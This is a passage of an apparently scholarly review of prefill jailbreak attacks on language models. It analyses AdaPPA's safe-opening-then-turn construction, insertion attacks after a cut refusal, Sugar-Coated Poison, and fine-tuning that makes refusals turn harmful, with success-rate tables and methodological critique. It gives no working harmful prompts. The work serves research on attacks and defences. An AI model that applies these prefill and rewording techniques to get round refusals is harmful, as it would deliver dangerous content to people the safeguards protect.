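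A drop in the refusal signal does not prove that the drop caused the harmful reply. The refusal score partly measures how ready the model is to write words of apology or inability, so it would fall in the middle of a cooperative answer. Kwon found a similar problem when measuring activations along the harm direction at the start of the reply. The reading was 2.80 without an attack, 0.22 with the compliant prefill, and −0.82 with a completely harmless opening. The words at a position can therefore change the reading whether or not they help an attack. Comparing scores with those of harmless replies, as *J-Anchor* does, sets a sensible zero point but does not fully remove this effect. The defence in the same paper is better evidence that the refusal signal matters, because it restores the signal and makes attacks succeed far less often.

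### Why the readings differ

Kwon found an unchanged harm signal, and *J-Anchor* found a weakened one. The results are compatible because they come from different token positions. At the end of the prompt, the harm signal is strong and the prefill cannot change it. At later tokens, new words shape the activations and both signals weaken. These tokens can still draw on the earlier information through attention, but the model does not turn it into a refusal.

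Within the reply, a probe's accuracy also depends on which token it reads. Zhang and colleagues took harmful and harmless conversations, stopped the replies at various points and inserted the markers that normally open the assistant's turn. Linear probes at those markers distinguished harmful from harmless text with more than 99.5% accuracy. Probes at the last ordinary token did consistently worse, and in Llama 3.1 8B the two groups overlapped more at that token as the reply grew longer. This is consistent with the lingering harmfulness signal in *J-Anchor*, because the average for harmful text can stay above the harmless average even when many individual cases overlap. Refusal is concentrated at the opening of a turn, which may explain why probes work so well at these markers.

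Other jailbreaks also produce harmful replies while the model registers harm. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, studied three attacks that change the user's message and did not test prefills. One attack, which rewrites the request, suppressed the harmfulness signal at the prompt, but the signal returned strongly once the model began to write the harmful answer. The refusal signal also returned but did not stop the reply. Chua and colleagues suggest that it came too late to change the reply's course, which fits Kwon's finding that intervention works only near the beginning.

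### Small models and short openings

Kwon ran the full set of experiments on only two chat models, with 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters, and *J-Anchor* covers four models with roughly 4 to 8 billion. Some results change even within this range of sizes. In a 7-billion-parameter chat model, blocking early attention to the prefill still reduced harmful content but did not bring back refusals. The refusal rate was 20% with the block and 24% without it.

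Larger models may also respond differently to text they did not write. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) found that chat models predict the next token with more certainty when continuing their own replies than when continuing another model's. The difference was almost absent at about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion. Part of the difference came from an internal signal of how unlikely the latest token was, so a prefill that the model would rarely write could affect that signal. Models could also report when someone had prefilled their reply. The experiments did not test whether such information makes a model more likely to refuse, but a model with 1.5 billion parameters could easily lack such a mechanism.

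Kwon counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, which can misclassify replies. In a check of 50 attacked replies, 48 had no refusal phrase, and 45 of those were judged harmful when read by hand. A separate automatic test for harmful content also supported the main results. The phrase search was less reliable after Kwon restored the harm signal, because many of the replies it did not count as refusals were harmless evasions. The 42% figure therefore probably understates how often restoring the signal made the reply safe.

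Both studies mainly used prefills that were compliant or harmful from the start, and this is the largest gap in the evidence on attacks with a safe opening. Kwon tested harmless openings only in a side experiment. They reduced refusal to between 0% and 7%, but when the opening agreed to write about a harmless subject, none of the replies gave harmful instructions, compared with 47% for the ordinary attack. Removing the refusal was not enough to produce harmful content, so the text that follows a safe opening matters a great deal.

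A refusal at the start of a reply might keep the refusal signal high for longer, but the signal may not last. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), a paper on protecting code-writing models from harmful fine-tuning, examined 68 requests for which the model's initial probability of refusing was between 0.6 and 0.9. The model still went on to write harmful content in 52 of them. Neither Kwon nor *J-Anchor* tracks the two signals across a shift point, where a reply turns from safe to harmful text. Kwon's position test covered only 22 tokens, and a shift point can come well after that.

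## Attacks that open with safe text and then turn

Kwon found that a harmless opening can stop a model from refusing without leading it to produce anything harmful. An attacker who starts with safe text therefore has to turn the reply towards the harmful subject later. The main published account of such an attack is *AdaPPA* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), released in September 2024 and published at ICASSP 2025, a signal processing conference. In their tests on one small model, adding a safe opening roughly doubled the success rate when the request kept its original wording. Their explanation for this gain is much less certain than the gain itself.

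### How AdaPPA is put together

AdaPPA (adaptive position pre-fill attack) has up to four parts, in this order: the original or reworded harmful request, a safe opening, a short transition, and some harmful text that begins to answer the request. The safe opening and the transition are optional, and AdaPPA uses them together. The shift point is where the transition ends and the harmful text begins.

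One helper model rewords the requests and another writes text for the prefills. The harmful text is specific to each request, but the six combinations that Lv and colleagues chose all open with a general-purpose safe answer, so the attack adapts mainly in what comes after the shift point. If one combination fails, AdaPPA can try another, whereas some attacks have a second model revise the failed prefill.

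Lv and colleagues expected the length of the harmful text to matter, because a model might react to a very long harmful passage by refusing. Trying every length would have taken too long, so they used a third of the text, two thirds, or all of it. They paired each length with and without the safe opening and transition, which gives the six combinations. If the safe opening has $a$ tokens, the transition $b$ and the full harmful text $m$, the length of the prefill is

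$$k = \lambda m \quad \text{or} \quad k = a + b + \lambda m, \qquad \lambda \in \{\tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}, 1\}.$$

Suppose the safe opening is 60 tokens long, the turn 10 and the harmful text up to 90. The model would start writing after 30, 60 or 90 tokens without the safe opening and turn, and after 100, 130 or 160 tokens with them. Adding a safe opening therefore changes both what the model has just read and how far into the reply it starts writing.

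The rewording presents the request as part of legitimate security work. To check that a reworded request $r$ still resembles the original $q$, Lv and colleagues turned each into a list of word weights, $V$, and calculated

$$S(q, r) = \frac{V_q \cdot V_r}{\|V_q\|\,\|V_r\|}.$$

The weights come from TF-IDF, which counts the words in a text and gives more weight to rarer ones. A score of 1 means that the two requests use the same words in the same proportions, and Lv and colleagues accepted any score of at least 0.6. The score is a weak check on meaning, because two ten-word requests that share nine equally weighted words score 0.9 even if the tenth word turns a request for an attack into a request for a defence. Some of the reworded requests may therefore have asked for milder material than the originals, which would make models more likely to answer them.

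### Pseudo-termination

Lv and colleagues built on the idea of shallow alignment. They proposed that a safe answer at the beginning creates an "illusion of completion", in which the model treats the safe part as a finished answer and becomes less likely to refuse what comes next. They call this pseudo-termination.

A prefill that opens with a refusal and then turns may work because most refusals in training data are short, so a model gets little training on how to continue after one. A transition can then lead the model to keep writing in a situation that safety training has hardly covered.

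But shallow alignment also suggests an objection: if a model treated the safe part as finished and the following text as a fresh start, it might become more likely to refuse at the shift point, as it is at the start of any reply. The clear signs of harm that Zhang and colleagues found at turn-opening markers partway through a reply support this objection. Lv and colleagues do not explain why the model would register an ending without also registering a new beginning, as pseudo-termination requires.

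### What the safe opening added

The best evidence for safe openings is an ablation, an experiment that adds or removes parts of a method to see what each contributes. Lv and colleagues ran it on ChatGLM3-6B, a Chinese open-weight model with about 6 billion parameters. The table gives the attack success rate for each combination of parts. The averages weight the three lengths equally.

| Harmful text supplied | Original request, no safe opening | Original request, safe opening | Reworded request, no safe opening | Reworded request, safe opening |
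|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 29.8% | 57.3% | 48.5% | 73.5% |
| Two thirds | 29.2% | 63.3% | 54.6% | 73.7% |
| All | 27.1% | 64.8% | 50.8% | 71.9% |
| Average | 28.7% | 61.8% | 51.3% | 73.0% |

With the original request, the safe opening raised the average success rate by 33.1 percentage points. Chance is unlikely to explain a gain that large. The test requests came from AdvBench, a standard collection of 520 harmful requests. All twelve success rates match whole numbers of successes out of 520, which suggests that Lv and colleagues used the full set. If they did, each rate has a standard error of only about 2 points.

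Rewording the request without a safe opening raised the average by 22.6 points. If the two gains simply added up, using both would give

$$28.7 + 33.1 + 22.6 = 84.4\%.$$

The measured average was 73.0%, about 11 points lower. Adding the safe opening to reworded requests raised the average by only 21.7 points, and rewording requests that already had a safe opening raised it by only 11.2. Some requests that succeed with one technique would also have succeeded with the other, so the combined gain is smaller than the sum of the separate gains.

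This overlap could occur even if the two techniques were unrelated and happened to work on some of the same requests. With neither technique, 71.3% of requests failed. The safe opening turned 46% of those failures into successes, and rewording turned 32% of them. If the two worked independently, both would succeed on about 15% of the original failures, or 10.5% of all requests. Subtracting that from 84.4% gives 73.9%, very close to the result measured in the ablation.

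The amount of harmful text mattered much less. With the original request and no safe opening, supplying all of the harmful text worked 2.7 points worse than supplying a third, a difference that could easily be chance. With the original request and a safe opening, more harmful text raised the rate from 57.3% to 64.8%. With both techniques, length made almost no difference. These results give little support to the idea that long harmful passages provoke refusals, at least at the lengths tested.

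AdaPPA's ablation does not test the transition separately from the safe opening. In its six combinations, the transition appears whenever the safe opening does, so the 33-point gain can be attributed only to the two together. The safe opening might have produced none of the gain without the transition, which might have produced part of it on its own.

### Results on ten models

Lv and colleagues then tested the full attack on ten models, all from 2024 or earlier. They compared it with three attacks that work through the user's message. TAP uses another model to generate and prune many versions of a request, PAP rewrites the request to make it more persuasive, and FuzzLLM generates variations from templates. The table compares AdaPPA with the best of the three on each model.

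| Model | AdaPPA | Best comparison attack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM3-6B | 98% | 61% (FuzzLLM) | 37 points |
| Vicuna-7B | 97% | 75% (FuzzLLM) | 22 points |
| Vicuna-13B | 98% | 67% (FuzzLLM) | 31 points |
| Baichuan2-7B | 96% | 88% (PAP) | 8 points |
| Baichuan2-13B | 94% | 74% (FuzzLLM) | 20 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 81% | 58% (PAP) | 23 points |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 60% (PAP) | 30 points |
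| Llama 3 8B | 31% | 25% (PAP) | 6 points |
| Llama 2 7B | 29% | 24% (PAP) | 5 points |
| Llama 2 13B | 28% | 19% (PAP) | 9 points |

In their abstract, Lv and colleagues report a 47% improvement in attack success rate on Llama 2. That figure matches the relative gain on the 13-billion-parameter version:

$$\frac{0.28 - 0.19}{0.19} \approx 0.47.$$

In absolute terms, AdaPPA succeeded on 9 more requests in every 100. Its relative gain was 21% on the smaller Llama 2 model and 24% on Llama 3. On GPT-4o, the success rate rose from 60% to 90%, a much larger absolute gain, but the relative gain of 50% is only slightly above the headline figure.

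The 98% for ChatGLM3-6B is also much higher than the 73.7% that the best single combination reached in the ablation. The main reason is probably that the ten-model comparison uses all six combinations and counts a request as successful if any of them works. Lv and colleagues also added successful attacks to the training data of their helper models, which may have raised the rate further. The ablation figures are therefore a better measure of how well a single prefill works.

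AdaPPA's results cover six combinations in one iteration, while the three comparison attacks had 50 iterations each. These counts are not equivalent, because a search method can send several messages in a single iteration and the count leaves out the training of AdaPPA's helper models. More importantly, none of the comparison attacks supplies the start of a reply, so the table shows only that AdaPPA as a whole did better than some well-known attacks of its time. Only the ablation compares a safe opening with an ordinary harmful one, and it covers a single model.

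### True or imitated prefill

The results on Llama 2 are strangely low for a prefill attack. Six combinations of carefully prepared text obtained harmful replies to 29% of requests from the 7-billion-parameter model. Qi and colleagues reached 42.1% on the chat version of that model with just five prefilled tokens, and Vega and colleagues did even better with a single opening per request. These studies used different requests and judges, which could explain some of the gap. But six attempts with more text should not do worse than a single attempt with five tokens.

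Lv and colleagues may have imitated a prefill by putting the safe opening in the user's message. That would explain the difference, because each model could still refuse immediately. They describe filling in the model's output, but they also call the combined text an attack prompt and write that the method relies on the model following instructions to produce the safe content first. They treat all ten models as black boxes, meaning that the attacker can only send text and read the replies.

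GPT-4o was almost certainly in this position, because OpenAI did not let users write an unfinished reply for the model to continue. However, Kien Do, a software developer in the research group of the security company Trend Micro, lists GPT-4o among the models that accepted a prefill but also lists OpenAI among the providers that block prefills, so the test may have used a different route to the model. A service can also accept a message labelled as the assistant's and then start a new turn after it, so that the model does not continue the message. Do's prefills succeeded on only 0.5% of attempts against GPT-4o mini, compared with AdaPPA's 81%. Much of AdaPPA's success on that model probably came from the rewording, the instructions in the message and the repeated attempts.

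The distinction also matters for explaining the ablation. The success of an imitated prefill depends on two steps:

$$P(\text{success}) = s \times c,$$

where $s$ is the probability that the model starts to write the opening it has been given, and $c$ is the probability that it then carries on into a harmful answer. With a true prefill, $s$ is 1 because the attacker has already written the opening. With an imitated one, $s$ may be small if the opening is harmful. A safe opening should raise it, since nothing in safety training discourages a model from starting with harmless text, and if the opening is a refusal, training actively favours it.

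This effect alone could produce the whole gain. Suppose $c$ is 0.82 with or without a safe opening, and the safe opening raises $s$ from 0.35 to 0.75. The success rate would then rise from 28.7% to 61.5%, almost exactly the averages for the original request in the ablation. These values of $s$ and $c$ are invented, but they show that the model could become easier to attack without any change in what happens at the shift point. The ablation can't test pseudo-termination, which is a claim about $c$, because it measures only the product of $s$ and $c$.

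Repeating the ablation with true prefills would settle much of this. The model has no chance to refuse a prefilled opening, so if a safe opening still raised the success rate, the gain would have to come from what happens after the opening.

An imitated prefill also makes the results harder to judge. A model that follows the instructions begins by repeating the attacker's text, including the harmful part, so a judge might count a copied passage as a success. Lv and colleagues used three automatic judges (Llama Guard 2, OpenAI's moderation tool and Google's Perspective) followed by a manual review, but do not say whether the reviewers ignored copied text. The ablation gives some evidence that copying was not the main cause of success. If it had been, supplying more harmful text should have raised the success rate consistently, but it did so only with the original request and a safe opening.

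### Other explanations for the gain

Autoregressive consistency explains why a safe opening may fail to protect a model, since the model continues from the most recent part of the reply, which is harmful. Lyu and colleagues use this idea to explain their insertion attack, in which a short harmful span follows part of a refusal. Consistency does not explain why safe text would make the attack work better than harmful text alone. If anything, a long safe passage should make the reply more likely to return to safety. The transition may cancel that effect, but this would only restore the success rate the attack had without the safe opening.

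Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) propose a different explanation in *Sugar-Coated Poison*. They suggest that as a model writes more harmless text, it pays less attention to the user's message and becomes less likely to refuse, which they call defense threshold decay. Their attack gets the model to write the safe text itself. The user's message starts with a harmless task whose meaning is the opposite of the harmful request, then directs the model to reverse its answer. This is not a prefill attack because no one else writes in the assistant's turn, but the reply moves from safe to harmful text as in AdaPPA.

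Wu and colleagues measured attention in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as it answered one harmless request. Over 512 generated tokens, the attention weight on the second half of the request fell from 0.3 to nearly zero, while the weight on the first half stayed at about 0.5. The model's attention to the text it had already written also grew more uneven. Its Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every token gets the same attention and approaches 1 when one token gets all of it, rose from 0.4 to 0.8.

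These changes would occur in almost any long reply. Attention weights add up to 1, so each new token competes with the request for a share. The Gini coefficient can also rise when the model's behaviour has not changed. If attention falls equally on the latest $j$ tokens out of $n$ and ignores the rest, the coefficient is

$$G = 1 - \frac{j}{n}.$$

A model that always attends to its latest 60 tokens would score 0.4 after 100 tokens and 0.8 after 300. The measurements also come from a single harmless request. They show where the model's attention went, but didn't test whether that affected refusal. Kwon's experiments are more informative on this point, because blocking attention to a prefill changed the model's replies.

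The attack worked well on models of its time. Wu and colleagues sent all 520 AdvBench requests to six models, allowed up to three attempts per request, and used GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model | ASR |
|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 96.2% |
| GPT-4 | 91.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 46.2% |

Retries in a different format, such as code or JSON, account for part of this. The basic message alone succeeded on 71.4% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 31.3% of those to Llama 3.1 405B. As with AdaPPA, a Llama model was the most resistant.

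Wu and colleagues also compared replies with about 256 and 512 tokens of harmless text before the turn, and the longer version succeeded more often. This is the most direct evidence that the amount of safe text matters. However, they controlled the length partly by changing the message, so the two versions differed in more than length. They also did not test a version with no harmless text, so their results don't show how much of the success depended on having harmless text at all.

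Fading attention and pseudo-termination lead to different predictions. If the attack works because the model attends less to the request as the response grows, a longer safe opening should work better, whether or not it reads like a complete answer. If the attack works because the opening seems complete, a short, finished answer should work better than a longer one that stops mid-sentence. Lv and colleagues did not vary the length or completeness of the safe opening in their ablation, so their results cannot support one explanation over the other.

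Testing base models is another way to separate the explanations, because these models have no trained safeguard for a safe opening to weaken. Kwon tested base models with ordinary prefills, but neither Lv nor Wu tested them.

### Evidence from other researchers

Sel, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the closest independent test in *BSAFE*. They were developing a defence and needed examples of replies that go wrong partway through, so they wrote 100 true prefills that begin with helpful text and then start a toxic passage. They tested these, along with 300 harmful requests and ordinary harmful prefills, on base and instruction-tuned versions of four small models. Google's Gemini 2.0 judged the replies.

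| Model | Helpful text, then harmful: base | Helpful text, then harmful: tuned | Harmful throughout: base | Harmful throughout: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 76% | 58% | 85.3% | 63.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 78% | 52% | 82.3% | 61.0% |
| Llama 3 1B | 83% | 69% | 92.0% | 77.0% |
| Llama 3 3B | 81% | 66% | 87.7% | 71.3% |

Even after a helpful beginning, the tuned models continued the harmful passage in more than half of their replies. The success rates were 5 to 9 points lower than for ordinary harmful prefills, whereas in AdaPPA's ablation a safe opening raised success by 22 to 33 points on average.

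Tuning reduced harmful continuations relative to the base models by an average of 18.3 points when the reply began with helpful text and 18.6 points when it was harmful throughout. These reductions are nearly equal, so they show no sign that a safe beginning weakens the safeguards added by tuning.

The two sets of prefills differed in other ways, so this is weak evidence against pseudo-termination. Many of the questions in the set of 100 were harmless, and the harm came from a biased or dangerous remark in the reply, whereas AdaPPA starts from a harmful request and uses an explicit transition. Each rate from the smaller set is also uncertain by about 5 points. A proper test would use the same harmful prefill in every trial and add a safe opening to half of them.

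Struppek and colleagues came close to such a test in their February 2026 study of 50 recent open-weight models. One of their 23 kinds of prefill began with unrelated encyclopedic text before agreeing to the request. Averaged over six large models, it ranked in neither the top three nor the bottom three, which puts its success rate between 19.6% and 67.3%. The attack could still work on these newer models when it opened with harmless text, but it succeeded less often than the best kinds of prefill. The opening text was also irrelevant to the request, so it could hardly have passed for a finished answer.

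Struppek and colleagues cite AdaPPA but do not test it. They leave the effects of prefill length and structure to future work, along with prefills that an attacker adds after a model has refused or completed a safe answer. Adding a prefill at that point would test pseudo-termination particularly well, because the model itself would have written the ending.

*SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists AdaPPA among 116 attacks but does not include it in the nine it tests on AdvBench requests. Those nine succeeded 34% of the time on average against a system with no added defences, and one of the older ones reached 76%, so an old attack can still work. There appears to be no published replication of AdaPPA or test of it on a model released in 2025 or 2026.

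## Harmful turns later in a reply

A refusal at the start of a reply usually protects the rest of it, provided that the model writes everything after the refusal. Kazdan, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured this in *No, of course I can!*, using Llama 3 8B, 300 harmful requests and GPT-4o as the judge. The model went on to write harmful content 3.67% of the time when they forced the reply to begin with a refusal, and 87% of the time when the opening was not a refusal. These rates are not far from the 1% and 95% given for the invented model in the first section.

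An attacker who can write in the assistant's turn can remove most of the protection by adding a few words of a harmful answer after the refusal.

### The insertion attack

Lyu and colleagues call this a random insertion attack. It needs a harmful request $x$, a refusal $r$ and a harmful answer $h$. They cut the refusal at a random position $i$ and add the first $q$ tokens of the harmful answer, with no transition between the two. The model then continues from

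$$[r_{1:i};\ h_{1:q}].$$

If an attacker cuts an 80-token refusal after 60 tokens and adds a 25-token harmful span, the model writes its first token at position 86. An ordinary prefill attack keeps none of the refusal ($i = 0$).

In the insertion attack, $q$ sets the amount of harmful text, and $i$ moves the model's starting point further into the reply without adding harmful text. An ordinary prefill has $i = 0$, so lengthening it both adds harmful text and starts the model further into the reply. Zhang and colleagues tested ordinary prefills of up to 2,500 harmful tokens. After 500 tokens, Gemma 2 9B refused at most 1.3% of requests in each of four test sets. That result cannot show whether the model complied because of the amount of harmful text or because of its distance from the start of the reply.

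Lyu and colleagues expected the attack to work because of autoregressive consistency, the assumption behind their theorem. For a partial reply $\tau$, they define a margin

$$\Phi(\tau) = \log p(h \mid \tau) - \log p(r \mid \tau),$$

where $h$ and $r$ now stand for a harmful and a refusing continuation. A margin of 0.7 means that the harmful continuation is about twice as probable. On this view, an attacker only has to reach some partial reply with a large margin, and the start of the reply is just one place to look for it.

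They tested the attack with the 330 instructions that Qi and colleagues had used. The model was a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat that they had fine-tuned further on ordinary refusals and harmless instructions. It therefore had more refusal training than the public version, but no training in recovering from harmful text. The table gives the average success rate and standard deviation over three runs.

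| Harmful tokens | Insertion attack | Ordinary prefill | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 76.6% ± 2.2 | 75.3% ± 3.0 | 1.3 points |
| 50 | 80.4% ± 1.4 | 80.4% ± 2.0 | 0.0 points |
| 75 | 83.6% ± 3.1 | 81.6% ± 2.7 | 2.0 points |
| 100 | 85.8% ± 3.0 | 84.3% ± 2.5 | 1.5 points |

The preceding refusal did not protect the model or make the attack much stronger, and every difference it made was smaller than the variation between runs. Going from 25 to 100 harmful tokens raised the success rate by about 9 points whether or not a refusal came first, so the amount of harmful text mattered more than its distance from the start of the reply. The public versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma 2 9B gave similar results, with success rates above 75%, and even a ten-token harmful span could turn a refusal into a harmful reply.

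A preceding refusal might still help against very short harmful spans. Qi and colleagues found that five harmful tokens were about three quarters as successful as 40. An ordinary prefill of 25 tokens already overcomes most of the model's resistance, so a refusal has little left to strengthen. Spans of one to five tokens would be a more sensitive test.

The averages also combine very different cutting points. In a 100-token refusal, one cut in ten leaves ten tokens or fewer, and another leaves more than 90. The table's average of 76.5% could come from success rates of 70% for early cuts and 83% for late ones. If a safe answer makes an attack easier by seeming complete, an idea called pseudo-termination, success should be highest when the cut comes at the very end of the refusal. Lyu and colleagues could check this by sorting their existing results by $i$.

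### What the success rates count

Lyu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model's next 50 tokens contained no phrase from a list of refusal phrases. A refusal written by the attacker does not affect the count, because the check covers only what the model adds. But a continuation without those phrases counts as a success even if it is harmless or incoherent.

This kind of check can greatly inflate a success rate. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Output Prefix Jailbreaks*, attacked Llama-2-7B-Chat with an ordinary prefill on 100 harmful requests. The measured success rate was 100% with a search for refusal phrases and 53% with a trained classifier. Qi and colleagues, who counted harmful replies, found a rate of 57% after 40 harmful tokens, far below the 80.4% that Lyu and colleagues report for 50. The insertion attack may therefore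 produce harmful content in closer to half of cases than four fifths.

The 50-token limit could raise the figures further. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models tend to finish a sentence before they refuse, and that harmful text continues longer after an unfinished prompt. A span cut at a fixed number of tokens will usually stop mid-sentence. If the model completes a long sentence and refuses at token 60, the attack still counts as a success.

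The comparison between the two attacks is more reliable than the individual rates, because both attacks used the same spans and the same check. But a broken-off refusal followed by a fragment of a harmful answer is odd text, and might produce more incoherent replies than an ordinary prefill. The phrase search would count those replies as successful attacks, which could hide a small protective effect.

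### Why AdaPPA found a large gain

In the ablation of *AdaPPA* on ChatGLM3-6B, a safe opening with a transition raised success on the original requests from 28.7% to 61.8%. The refusal in the insertion attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat added at most 2 percentage points. Success on Llama-2-7B-Chat could rise less because an ordinary prefill already succeeded on three quarters of requests, but that alone does not explain the difference. AdaPPA's safe opening turned 46% of failures into successes, while the refusal turned between 0% and 11%.

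The likeliest explanation is that AdaPPA used an imitated prefill, and that its gain came from $s$, the probability that the model starts to write the prescribed opening. The insertion attack is a true prefill, so $s = 1$ and the results measure only $c$, the probability that the reply then turns harmful, which the refusal hardly changed. If $c$ did not change on ChatGLM3-6B either, then $s$ must have risen by a factor of

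$$\frac{61.8}{28.7} \approx 2.15.$$

A model could easily be twice as willing to start writing a prescribed text when the text begins harmlessly. Sel and colleagues' results with true prefills also fit this explanation, since a helpful beginning did not raise the prefills' success rate.

Other differences could also have contributed:

- **The safe text.** AdaPPA used a general-purpose safe answer and a transition. Lyu and colleagues cut a refusal at a random token and added no transition, so their results say nothing about what a transition can do.
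- **The model.** AdaPPA itself reached only 29% on Llama 2 7B, even with six attempts per request, so a gain on ChatGLM3-6B may not carry over.
- **The harmful text.** Its length made little difference in most of AdaPPA's ablation but had a clear effect in the insertion attack.
- **The judge.** AdaPPA's results went through automatic classifiers and a manual review. A phrase search that already counts most replies as successes may miss a gain that a stricter judge would find.

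Chae, Jin and Kim (2025), in *From Threat to Tool*, also report a gain from placing text later. Their method tracks the model's next-token probabilities and adds a fixed phrase when refusal words become likely. On Llama 3.1 8B, refusal words often became likely around the third token and sometimes as late as the sixteenth. They compared this method with a fixed phrase at the start of the reply, scoring both with GPT-4o and with StrongREJECT, which was designed to measure jailbreak success more precisely.

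| Test set | GPT-4o: at start | GPT-4o: later | StrongREJECT: at start | StrongREJECT: later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 71.0% | 73.0% | 28.0% | 64.0% |
| HarmBench | 60.0% | 63.1% | 12.5% | 52.5% |
| HEx-PHI | 68.0% | 72.9% | 33.1% | 72.1% |
| AdvBench | 74.2% | 93.9% | 27.1% | 91.4% |

The later position added only 2 to 5 points on three of the four sets when GPT-4o judged the replies, but 36 to 64 points on all four when StrongREJECT did. The method also prevents the model from ending its reply by adding another phrase whenever the model would stop. This may have produced longer and fuller answers, which could explain the large gap between the two judges' results. The gain is therefore weak evidence for an effect of position.

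One experiment could settle most of this. Researchers would pair each request with a fixed harmful span and vary what comes before the span: nothing, a refusal cut short, a complete refusal, or a complete refusal with a transition. They would test each version both as a true prefill and inside the user's message, and the judge would read only what the model added. When the text is in the user's message, they would also record how often the model begins to write the prescribed text, which measures $s$ directly.

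If AdaPPA's gain came from $s$, safe text would help only in the user's message. If the transition mattered, the fourth version would also do better as a true prefill. If pseudo-termination were real, the attack would succeed more often with a complete refusal than with a truncated one, even without a transition. Running the experiment on two open-weight models, ChatGLM3-6B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, would show how much the results depend on the model.

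### The same text before and after the turn marker

Moving text from the user's message into the reply has a much larger effect than moving it within the reply. For each request, Wang and colleagues wrote a short snippet that restated the request's aim as the beginning of an answer, and placed it either at the end of the user's message or at the start of the reply. The two inputs differ mainly in whether the snippet comes before or after the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

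According to the classifier, the snippet succeeded on Llama 3 8B for 2% of 100 requests when placed at the end of the user's message and 48% when placed at the start of the reply. On AdvBench, the figures were 1% and 52%. Wang and colleagues highlight a larger contrast, 2% against 69%, but their detailed results give the 69% for a variant that also removed the harmful request from the user's message. Comparing 2% with 48% is fairer because only the snippet's position changed.

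Moving the snippet into the reply had a success rate of only 2% on GPT-3.5 Turbo for both sets of requests. Wang and colleagues suspected that a filter was reacting to the request. Li and colleagues, however, reached 91% on GPT-3.5 Turbo with a prefill. The two teams used different requests and judges, and the service may not have handled the supplied text the same way both times.

Wang and colleagues attribute the effect on Llama 3 8B to attention. In every layer except the first, the snippet received far more attention when it was in the reply than when it was in the user's message. They did not alter the attention to see whether the replies changed, so the extra attention may be a side effect rather than the cause. Distance is unlikely to explain the difference, since only a few marker tokens separate a snippet in the user's message from the model's first word.

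The marker is a better candidate, because refusal is concentrated immediately after it. When the snippet is in the user's message, the marker comes between the snippet and the model's first word, but in the insertion attack no marker separates the harmful span from the model's next token. This would explain why a refusal earlier in the same turn offers so little protection.

### Refusals that turn harmful after fine-tuning

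Some models abandon a refusal even when nobody adds harmful text after it. Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *No Two Devils Alike*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten harmful requests with compliant answers. They then prefilled its replies with refusals from the original model. With 50 tokens of refusal prefilled, the fine-tuned model still wrote about half as many unsafe replies as with no prefill.

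Kazdan and colleagues produced the same weakness with harmless data. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 5,000 harmless requests, each paired with a refusal followed by a normal answer. The model still began with a refusal for 86% of harmful requests, but the share of these refusals that turned harmful rose from 3.67% to 65%. When the reply did not open with a refusal, the rate of harmful replies stayed at 87%. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples raised the attack's success rate on harmful requests from 8.6% to 57% for GPT-4o and from 1.3% to 72% for Claude 3 Haiku.

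These results suggest that a refusal protects the rest of a reply largely because the model has learned that answers rarely follow refusals. Training on examples that break this pattern removes much of the protection. Training models to adopt an obedient persona had less predictable effects. Kazdan and colleagues found harmful content after only 5% of refusals, while Leong and colleagues found that persona training weakened refusals even more than training on harmful examples did. The two teams used different models and judges, and one trained on thousands of examples while the other used ten.

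*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* reports the same failure in a coding model. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 300 harmful coding examples and sent it 110 harmful requests without a prefill. They grouped the requests by the model's initial probability of refusing and counted the replies that began with a refusal but then gave harmful content.

| Initial probability of refusing | Requests | Refusals that turned harmful |
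|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.6 | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| 0.6–0.9 | 68 | 52 (76%) |
| 0.9–1.0 | 32 | 22 (69%) |

In total, 83 of the 110 replies (75%) turned harmful after a refusal. The rate was lower when the model was more likely to refuse at first, but this could be chance, because the two larger groups differed by 8 points with a standard error of about 10. Kazdan and colleagues found a similar rate, 78%, when they trained Llama 3 8B on harmful examples and forced its replies to begin with a refusal. For models fine-tuned this way, a test that checks only the first few words of a reply would miss most of the harmful content.

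## How much adapting the opening changes success

An attacker who can write in the assistant's turn can use the same opening for every request, write a new one for each, or revise one until it works. Revising until it works has produced some of the highest reported success rates. An adapted prefill may do better because it is relevant to the request, because the attacker had more attempts, or because its wording happens to suit the model. Most experiments change at least two of these factors at once.

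### Fixed and revised prefills

Li and colleagues compared a fixed compliant prefill with prefills revised by a second model. The second model wrote an opening, the target model continued it, and a judge scored the result. If the attempt failed, the second model revised the opening and tried again. A model also judged the final replies.

| Model | Fixed prefill | Revised prefill | Gain | Share of failures that revision overcame |
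|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 57.1% | 99.6% | 42.5 points | 99% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 49% | 88% | 39 points | 76% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12% | 23% | 11 points | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4% | 12% | 8 points | 8% |

Revising the opening helped most on the models where the fixed phrase already worked about half the time. A separate detector may have cut off the Claude models' replies, and a better opening can do little to prevent that. Both Claude models also predate Anthropic's decision to stop accepting prefills, so the attack would no longer work in this form on Anthropic's current models.

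A later version of the paper covers fourteen models, and the revised prefills succeeded more than 99% of the time on several of them. It also finds that a prefill shifts the probabilities for the first token the model generates from refusal towards compliance. That explains why a compliant prefill works, but it would explain the gain from revision only if revised prefills shifted the probabilities further than the fixed one did.

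### How much more attempts could explain

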